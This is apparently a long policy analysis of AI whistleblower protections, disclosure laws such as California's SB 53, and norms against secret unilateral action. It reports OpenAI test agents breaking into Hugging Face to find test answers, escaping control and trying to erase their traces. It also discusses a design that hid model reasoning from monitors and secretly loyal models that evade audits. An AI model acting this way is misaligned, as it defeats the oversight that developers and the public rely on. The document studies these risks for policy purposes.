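| Korbak | The way Korbak communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
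| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | The work involved other companies, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | It was an accident, made possible by access that the IT department had failed to remove, and Wang reported it within minutes |

These reasons differ. Wang's has nothing to do with outside evaluators, which is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI was simply punishing people for talking to METR. The difference could also mean that the company looked for a separate excuse to dismiss each person. Disappearing messages are also ambiguous, because people use them both to hide leaks and to keep ordinary conversations private.

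By the end of October, OpenAI had not said what information it believed the researchers had shared, or which rules it believed they had broken. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether the three revealed secrets that could help a competitor, committed technical violations that OpenAI would normally have overlooked, or did nothing wrong. In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had fired other staff for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and urged Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. Constantin reports that they gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions.

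The dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI was right about all three. The researchers wrote that communications about their dismissal were making colleagues "afraid to speak". They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because staff who do not know which conversation broke the rules will tend to avoid all such conversations. OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing any secrets by publishing examples of what its employees may tell an evaluator and letting its foundation's Safety and Security Committee review dismissals of safety staff.

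The timing of the dismissals made matters worse, because they came less than three weeks after Altman endorsed wide access for outside evaluators and two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord. Koch (2026) concludes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and is not neutral, but evaluators do depend on employees who feel free to answer questions.

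This was the second such dispute at OpenAI in 2026. In January, the company dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after the executive objected to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such a case. An honest company would find it almost as hard to prove its innocence, so it matters a great deal which side bears the burden of proof.

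### What the law covers

Three sets of rules could apply to AI whistleblowers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is still a bill. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill | EU rules |
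|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or security that could let someone steal the technology | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws |
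| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and people working for the company with power to investigate | The company's reporting channel or public authorities, and the public in limited cases |

SB 53 partly fills the gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about, because a covered employee can report a danger even if no law has been broken. But the danger must pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

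An employee can also report that a large developer has broken the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow. This gives some promises legal force, but breaking a promise that appears only in a separate voluntary policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, may not violate SB 53.

The law is narrowest in whom it covers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments restricted eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A product engineer who happens to notice that a test never took place may not be covered, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality.

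SB 53 handles the burden of proof well for the employees it covers. An employee only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, which helps people who expect little time. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share reports with their directors at least quarterly. Quarterly reports could still reach directors too late for a decision as quick as the release of Astra.

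Korbak and Balesni would probably count as covered employees because they investigated a serious incident, while Wang's position is less clear. But SB 53 does not protect reports to METR or to Greenblatt, because neither is a public authority or an OpenAI employee. The researchers would have a better case if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for warning managers that Astra's design made it dangerously hard to monitor. OpenAI, which has not had to prove its account of mishandled information publicly, would then have to prove it in court.

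The federal bill would have protected more people, including Wang, and a wider range of warnings. If the Department of Labor had not decided a complaint within 180 days, the employee could take it to court, and the court could order reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights. It would still not protect warnings made to Greenblatt. It might cover those made to METR, because a lawyer could argue that an evaluator investigating at OpenAI's request was working for the company and had the power to investigate.

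Congress had not passed the bill by the time of the dismissals. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging lawmakers to widen the existing proposals. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups set out minimum requirements for an AI law, but mentioned whistleblower protection only among other measures that deserved attention. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

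Congress can cancel employees' rights under California's SB 53, though a company cannot. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, California's whistleblower provisions could disappear before Congress had replaced them.

The EU rules protect more channels than either American law. An employee can go public if a report has not led to appropriate action in time, or immediately if they have good reason to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. The employer must prove that any later mistreatment had another cause. The rules still cover only suspected breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach.

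The EU rules have two drawbacks in the 2026 case. The directive takes effect through national laws, which may not help someone employed by an American company in California. The private conversations with Greenblatt or METR were also neither reports to an authority nor, on the researchers' account, attempts to inform the public. An OpenAI employee in Dublin who reported the same worries to the European Commission's AI Office would be in a much stronger position.

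Legislators could close the most obvious gap by protecting disclosures to any evaluator the company has allowed to examine its safety. The company would already have chosen to trust that evaluator with confidential material. This change would have covered Korbak's dealings with METR and still let OpenAI object to unauthorised conversations with anyone else. None of the three sets of rules offers whistleblowers a reward, the one measure for which Dyck and colleagues found strong evidence.

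### Secrets that could help rivals or attackers

Companies have good reasons to restrict what their employees say. Describing a new training method could save a competitor months of work, and explaining how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the attack. OpenAI also had grounds to fear espionage. Shortly before the dismissals, authorities arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal. If a developer tolerated every leak by a well-meaning employee, its secrets would be easy to steal, and the AI race might become more dangerous.

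Often, though, an employee can describe a danger without explaining how to build anything. The two employees who warned about monitoring could have told a regulator that OpenAI was testing powerful models without watching them properly. A competitor would have learned almost nothing useful from that.

The Astra dispute is harder because the warning and the secret overlapped. The worry was that a particular design hid the model's reasoning from the people supposed to monitor it, and explaining this fully would also reveal to competitors that the design worked. Removing the technical details, as Balesni claims to have done, would protect most of the secret but might leave an outsider unable to judge whether the worry was justified.

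The best person to receive a report is someone who can hear the details and has a duty not to repeat them. American law already takes this approach with trade secrets. Since 2016, a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, has been immune from trade secret liability. But this immunity requires a suspected violation, so it may not protect someone who reports a grave but legal risk.

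Extending the immunity to reports of serious risks would remove much of the case for silencing employees, because a company could no longer argue that warning the government also means informing its competitors. The official who received the report would need secure systems, enough technical knowledge to judge it, and the power to demand the company's records. Without these, an employee who thought a catastrophe was months away would still be tempted to call a journalist.

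## Laws that require disclosure

A disclosure law requires companies to report dangers, so the authorities don't have to wait for an employee to come forward. California's SB 53 has required this of large AI developers since January 2026, alongside the whistleblower protections already described. It also gives legal force to safety policies that companies used to follow voluntarily.

### How a voluntary policy becomes a legal duty

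California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The company decides what to promise on each subject, so a developer that skips testing a model for hacking ability breaks the law only if its framework promised to test every model for it.

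With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A materially false statement about compliance is a separate violation, unless the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

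### California, New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accompanies it. Signing the code gives a company an accepted way to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and a company that refuses to sign must show this by other means. The fines in the table's last column come from the AI Act.

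| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice (safety chapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
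| What they must publish | The framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk. The AI Office gets fuller versions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
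| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's revenue threshold spares small companies, but it also lets a start-up with little revenue and billions of dollars from investors train a frontier model without publishing a framework. The start-up would still have to report incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. The computing threshold may also become too high, because better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with fewer operations. Every year from 2027, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions that set these thresholds, but only the legislature can adopt them.

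### What a $1 million fine could deter

A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in the amount of the $1 million fine in about 17 and a half hours. Gallagher notes that Anthropic was reportedly approaching revenue of $20 billion a year in early 2026, a rate at which it would take in $1 million in 26 minutes.

Delay and doubt about enforcement further reduce the fine's weight in a developer's decision. Suppose a developer at the $500 million threshold thinks the state has a 50% chance of winning a case, that the fine would come a year after the breach, and that δ for that year is 0.2. The developer would then value the fine at $100,000 ($1 million × 0.5 × 0.2), less than two hours' revenue. Releasing a model one month earlier could be worth far more. The fine therefore cannot deter anyone who thinks the next year is decisive and stands to gain much from a breach.

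The European fine is more serious. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, which would count as $60 million on the same assumptions. That might stop a company from skipping a test to save money, but probably not from breaking a rule to win a race for a technology it expects to transform the world.

A violation can harm a company beyond the fine. A lawsuit can expose internal documents, and a finding that the company broke the law may worry customers and investors more than a change of policy would. Large companies also employ lawyers to prevent violations of any size, and these lawyers may insist on a promised test even when an executive would willingly pay the fine. But the same lawyers have a reason to keep the framework free of demanding promises.

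### The company can rewrite its own framework

SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company change it. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's permission, and the new version can be weaker than the old one.

Roughly four weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release. In that time, a developer could loosen its framework, release a model that the old version would have held back, and publish the change afterwards, still within the 30 days. The report that accompanies the model might alert careful readers, but only once the model was in use. The EU code gives companies five business days to send a changed framework to the AI Office. Editing that framework also does not release a company from the AI Act's own duty to assess and reduce serious risks.

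A company can also write an undemanding legal framework from the start. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed RSP remained voluntary. The promise to pause that Anthropic later withdrew was in the RSP. OpenAI's separate legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, dates from May 2026.

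Supporters of disclosure laws answer that a visible retreat is useful information, because a dated change with a written justification gives employees, investors and legislators something specific to object to. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which legislators may lock in bad rules by acting early or leave the public exposed by waiting. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the law's lack of prescribed standards is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best.

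This is a good argument if the evidence reaches someone who can act on it before the crucial decisions are made. Anthropic's critics could analyse its retreat in detail because both versions of the RSP were public and the old one was specific. A vague framework would have given them less to analyse, since a company that promises little rarely has to retreat. Even with detailed evidence, a legislature may need a year or more to pass a law, and someone who expects little time thinks the crucial decisions will have been made by then.

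Gallagher would rather have outsiders write the standards. In the US, an expert nonprofit writes companies' accounting rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. Similarly, the government could decide what level of AI safety it wants, and licensed private bodies could work out how to measure it. Companies could then no longer rewrite the rules alone, but setting up bodies with enough expertise would take time.

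### The Hugging Face breach and later incidents

OpenAI's runaway agents put the reporting rules to the test within seven months of SB 53 taking effect. In July 2026 the company was testing the hacking skills of agents that ran on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger unreleased one. The agents ran without the filters OpenAI uses on public products, and they had tasks they could not complete. Fortune (2026) describes messages in which they discussed whether the missing information might be on an outside website. They broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure first, then into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

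| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face, taking about 17,600 actions, most of which fail |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has broken in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| Late July | OpenAI discloses that the agents also used four accounts on other services |
| September | News reports reveal incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites |

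The dates of the attack come from a timeline in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public account, and the company did not yet know whose agent it had caught, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI apparently did not know either, as it has said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) adds that the agents got into the four other accounts with login details left exposed online.

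OpenAI has less of an excuse for the later incidents. Koch writes that the company kept at least one quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it, and refused to tell members of Congress about others when they asked. In his explanation, Altman conceded the delay but gave no reason for it: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

### Which reporting duties applied

California officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, one from a loss of control and the other from tampering with or stealing model weights. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same high bar as in the law's whistleblower provisions. Nobody suggested that the breach had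 caused harm on that scale.

The remaining kind requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The breach arguably qualified. *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026) cites investigations which found that hundreds of agents had worked together to escape and had tried to erase the traces so that OpenAI's engineers wouldn't find them. OpenAI could reply that an attack that mostly failed did not show a danger of catastrophe. The statute doesn't explain how to measure an increase in risk, so the company and the state could disagree in good faith.

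The law is narrow partly by design. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

Even a broader definition might have changed little in July. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and OpenAI would probably have met that deadline, since it announced its responsibility five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The state would also have kept the report confidential, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests and requires only a yearly summary without names. A broader definition would have helped with the later incidents, because a company that stays silent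 for weeks could miss the deadline.

New York's 72-hour rule was not yet in force. The EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits these events more closely, and OpenAI has signed the code. But the AI Act mainly governs models on the European market, and one of the two models was unreleased, so lawyers could dispute whether the deadline applied.

When companies must report what they discover, those that monitor their models poorly discover less and so have less to report. OpenAI proposed a remedy in August when it asked California to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had opposed the law. The proposal would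 also burden OpenAI's competitors, but it addresses the failure that mattered most in July. Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants companies to be required to report incidents in internal testing and preserve the logs.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law, as well as its own policy, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes OpenAI as "confident in our compliance". The company said that the model had completed its full testing process and that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier,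 weaker model had already led public tests of autonomous work.

Before SB 53, this would have been an argument about what a voluntary document meant. Now a court could settle it, but only the attorney general can sue under the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The group's second allegation, in September, depends less on interpretation. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the documents OpenAI published with the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and pointed to its evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project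 says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but that would not fully answer the complaint, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of the results from catastrophic risk assessments it makes under its framework. If a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

Attorneys general have responded to the Hugging Face breach mostly with older laws. On 3 August, fifteen of them, none from California, wrote to Altman on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They cited consumer protection and data privacy laws, and told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop such hacking tests until it could show that it could run them safely. The letter did not itself compel OpenAI to do any of this.

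California went further and opened a formal investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena for evidence at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued both OpenAI's corporation and the foundation that controls it. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

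The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly supervised its experiments, when it had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. If that theory succeeds, reassuring statements outside a company's legal framework could become costly too. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, also reports an allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

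California is asking for both money and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. The order could matter more to people who expect little time, because it could prevent the next dangerous test, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. But the state filed its suit more than four months after the attack, and OpenAI had released Astra in the meantime.

### Federal attempts to override state law

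Federal law can override SB 53's disclosure duties and whistleblower protections. The state law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

In July 2025, Congress rejected a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In September, the Federal Communications Commission began asking whether it had the power to override such laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected in December (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

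In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards to replace them. There is a reasonable case for one national rule, since a developer in three states might otherwise face three definitions of an incident and three deadlines. A bill more comprehensive than the March plan, which OpenAI and Anthropic both support, was still before Congress when California sued.

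The uncertainty weakens state laws even while they remain in force. If the developer in the earlier example also saw a 50% chance that Congress would cancel SB 53 before a court could impose the fine, the expected fine would fall from $100,000 to $50,000. California's lawsuit might be safer, because a federal law aimed at state AI rules could leave general consumer protection and nuisance law unchanged.

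## Norms against secret unilateral action

Disclosure laws, audits and whistleblower channels deter people who expect others to find out in time. Someone who acts alone and in secret may finish before anyone can object, and a person who expects a catastrophe soon may feel obliged to act this way. Under a norm against secret unilateral action, people are expected to tell others, and usually to get their agreement, before taking a step that could affect everyone. The norm matters even among people who only want to do good, because whoever is most optimistic about a step will act first.

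### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten developers each consider the same drastic step, such as publishing a powerful model's weights. The step would do harm, but each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If each acts on its own judgment, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each actor's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. Nobody is selfish, and the errors average out to zero. But the highest estimate decides whether the action is taken, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. If an action's true value is below zero by the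 size of a typical error, a single actor will take it about 16% of the time, but at least one of four actors will take it about 50% of the time.

These figures assume that people make mistakes independently. If all ten developers relied on the same flawed forecast, they would be wrong together, so the risk would stay close to 10% and consulting one another would help less.

The curse also applies when any one actor can block something good. If a joint pause needed all ten developers, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, it would fail 65% of the time.

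Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The simplest is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. This can fail if it takes too long, if the actors don't know who else faces the same choice, or if they still disagree afterwards.

An actor who can't consult anyone can discount their own judgement, as a sensible bidder does. They should ask what the action would be worth if everyone else who considered it had decided against it. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two actors, each should wait until the estimate exceeds 0.54 times the typical error, and with four, until it exceeds the typical error itself. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that people who allow for their own fallibility in this way act more cautiously, so the curse isn't inevitable.

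The third remedy is to let the group decide, through existing laws and customs or a majority vote. If the ten developers voted, the chance that six or more would wrongly favour the harmful step is about one in 7,000. When a vote is impossible, each developer can imagine how one would go and act only if the proposal would pass. People can still argue that the group is wrong, as long as they don't act alone on that belief. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines.

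### When deferring to the group is wrong

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military situation in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the result might change if outsiders could vote too. This seems right for AI companies, where most of the people able to expose a danger are employees with shares in the company and most of those it threatens are outsiders.

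Deferring is also a mistake when the institution in charge is biased, or when people are already too reluctant to act. The earlier example of thirty employees who might report a breach uses the same arithmetic as the curse, but whether the 60% chance of a report is desirable depends on whether the report would expose a broken promise or give away a dangerous method. Fear of retaliation already keeps many whistleblowers quiet, and a general norm of deference would probably make this problem worse. The case for deferring is stronger for irreversible acts and for people who face little pressure to hold back, such as a chief executive.

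*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that history doesn't support a principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have offset a strong bias against dissent in earlier societies. History is also a poor guide to acts that could end humanity, because nobody would be left to record the failures.

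### What urgency and secrecy add

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed.

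Rotblat's case shows how a deadline can reverse a cautious decision, though Bostrom and colleagues do not say that he chose wrongly. Someone who fears that a rival is months away has little time to find out whether the rival exists, and overestimating the danger makes action seem more necessary.

Secrecy excludes people who might correct a developer's mistakes. The developer can consult only those who know about the project, and they often work on it and want it to succeed. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to discount their own judgement, because they don't know how many others face the same choice. If several developers each believe they are the only one facing it, none of them will be cautious enough.

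Nobody can punish an act they don't know about, and if the act makes the developer powerful enough, nobody will be able to punish it later either.

### The debate over a "pivotal act"

Some people in AI safety have argued for a "pivotal act" of this kind, in which one group would use powerful AI to prevent everyone else from building AI that could destroy the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, made the best-known case for it in 2022.

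Yudkowsky argued that other developers would gain the ability to destroy the world soon after the first one did, and that sooner or later one of them would be careless. A careful developer would therefore achieve little by keeping only its own system safe. An AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop the others, because it could do only what people already could. He concluded that somebody would have to use a dangerously powerful AI to do something drastic. His example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI, which he offered to illustrate the power required, not as a plan.

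Suppose a catastrophe is 90% likely without a secret unilateral act, and the act has a 50% chance of causing one but otherwise removes the danger. The act would then lower the risk from 90% to 50%. But both estimates would come from the group that wanted to act, and the first group to act would tend to be the one whose estimates most favour acting.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees that humanity needs to change course and that no weak AI could bring this about alone. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch argues against a single company planning to make that change. Rivals would fear that the company might destroy the world by mistake, and would race to carry out their own plans first. The company would also need staff willing to violate other people's property and national borders, and its chief executive would have to worry that those staff might one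 day turn an AI on the company itself.

The repeated game described earlier supports Critch on this point. Rivals who expect the winner to disable them have more to gain from cutting corners and less reason to value a relationship that will end when someone wins. The plan therefore raises the temptation T and lowers δ even if nobody ever carries it out.

Critch prefers a "pivotal process", in which several governments and companies each carry out part of the change. One example is an "AI immune system", which would combine far better internet security with a network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this would need some authority to monitor the world's computers and deal with countries that refused. On this view, a pivotal process sounds less frightening than unilateral action only because Critch left the details vague.

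Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work doesn't remove the coercion. But sharing means several institutions have to be wrong at once for a mistaken plan to go ahead, and it lets them stop partway. It also causes delay, so the disagreement depends largely on whether governments could act before a careless developer caught up. Critch thinks a company could persuade them by demonstrating alarming abilities to neutral outsiders before anyone built the most dangerous systems, an option the company gives up if it keeps those abilities secret.

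### Models that only the developer can see

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from Apollo Research, examines "internal deployment", the use of an AI system only inside the company that built it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer as the models become able to do AI research, because this would speed up the companies' own work and hide their progress from competitors.

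An internal model may lack the safeguards that customers get. For example, researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be allowed to edit the code that trains its successor or monitors its own behaviour. If it has secret goals, it could build them into the next model.

A few months of secrecy could hide years of AI progress. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, cites an estimate that once AI can fully automate AI research, there is a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within four months. Outsiders who saw only public models might then be years behind in understanding what a company could do.

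*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that regulators may not know what to ask for about internal models, because these don't generate the user complaints, research tests and news reports that public models do. It finds gaps in all four of the American and European frameworks it examines. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a company's code and model weights, but they could enforce this only after a system had been released externally. California's SB 53 covers internal use but doesn't define which changes to a model a company must report between its quarterly summaries, and a company can change an internal model continuously because no customers depend on a stable version.

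The EU's AI Act may reach further. Stix and colleagues think it could apply once a company makes a model available for its own use, even if the company never sells the model. But Kwon and Casper note that the most detailed reports are due only when a company puts a model on the market.

Companies could also give notice before a model exists. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that they disclose when a training run will start and finish, how much computing power it will use, what abilities they expect and who will test the model. Companies need this information for their own planning, so reporting it would cost little compared with the training run.

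Outsiders could check the answers against one another. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second would carry out about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% of capacity. A company that reported a tenth of that figure would have to explain the difference. Satellite images can also reveal gas turbines or power lines at a large data centre. These checks are better at detecting an undisclosed training run than at showing how dangerous the model will be.

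### Systems secretly loyal to a few leaders

An internal model could also serve somebody's private aims. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. The actor might be a foreign government or an executive at the company that built the model.

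Today an executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would need help from engineers, any of whom might report it. Davidson and colleagues describe how this protection could disappear once AI systems do most of the research. A chief executive could then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and an army might eventually buy weapons controlled by one of them. The earlier calculations about whistleblowers depended on the number of witnesses, and here there might be none.

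Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone might seize power believing that a global catastrophe would follow otherwise. This is close to the reasoning behind a pivotal act. They also expect less scrutiny in a crisis, when a government might use emergency powers to rush AI systems into service.

The full scenario requires AI well beyond what existed at the time of the April 2025 report, but parts of it have already appeared. According to the 2026 position paper, researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models in ways that evade black-box audits, which examine only a model's answers. Investigators also found that one publicly available frontier model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A model might acquire that habit without anyone intending it, so the finding doesn't prove a plot, but it does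 show that a model can favour one person without its users knowing.

In January 2026, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* judged that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty, but warned that this might change. A loyalty that appears only after a specific trigger, a possibility described in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, is the hardest to test for because an auditor may never type the right words. Forethought also suggests that defenders may succeed only if the company has recorded all its training data. Companies can't recreate such a record later, so they would have to start keeping it before they knew whether they needed it.

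### Making the norm enforceable

A norm that only requires people to be open is vague about what counts as a breach and sets no definite penalty. Requiring advance notice of training runs above a stated size would define a breach more clearly, since any unannounced run of that size would be one, whatever the developer's intentions. OpenAI's late disclosure of several agent incidents shows why the notice needs a deadline.

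Requiring several people to approve an action would prevent some mistakes. If each of the ten developers in the first example needed approval from a second person, who also had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that somebody would take the harmful step would fall from 65% to about 10%. The requirement would also block some good actions. If each person recognises a good action 90% of the time, a lone developer who needed a second person's approval would take it 81% of the time instead of 90%. With ten such developers, at least one would still almost certainly take it.

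A second approver has to be able to refuse, so a subordinate whom the chief executive can dismiss adds little protection. Stix and colleagues suggest borrowing from the rules for nuclear weapons, which require more than one person to authorise access. They also suggest a board to oversee internal deployment, possibly with outside members. Davidson and colleagues add that security measures must hold against senior executives, since an executive who can switch off the controls can get around any approval rule.

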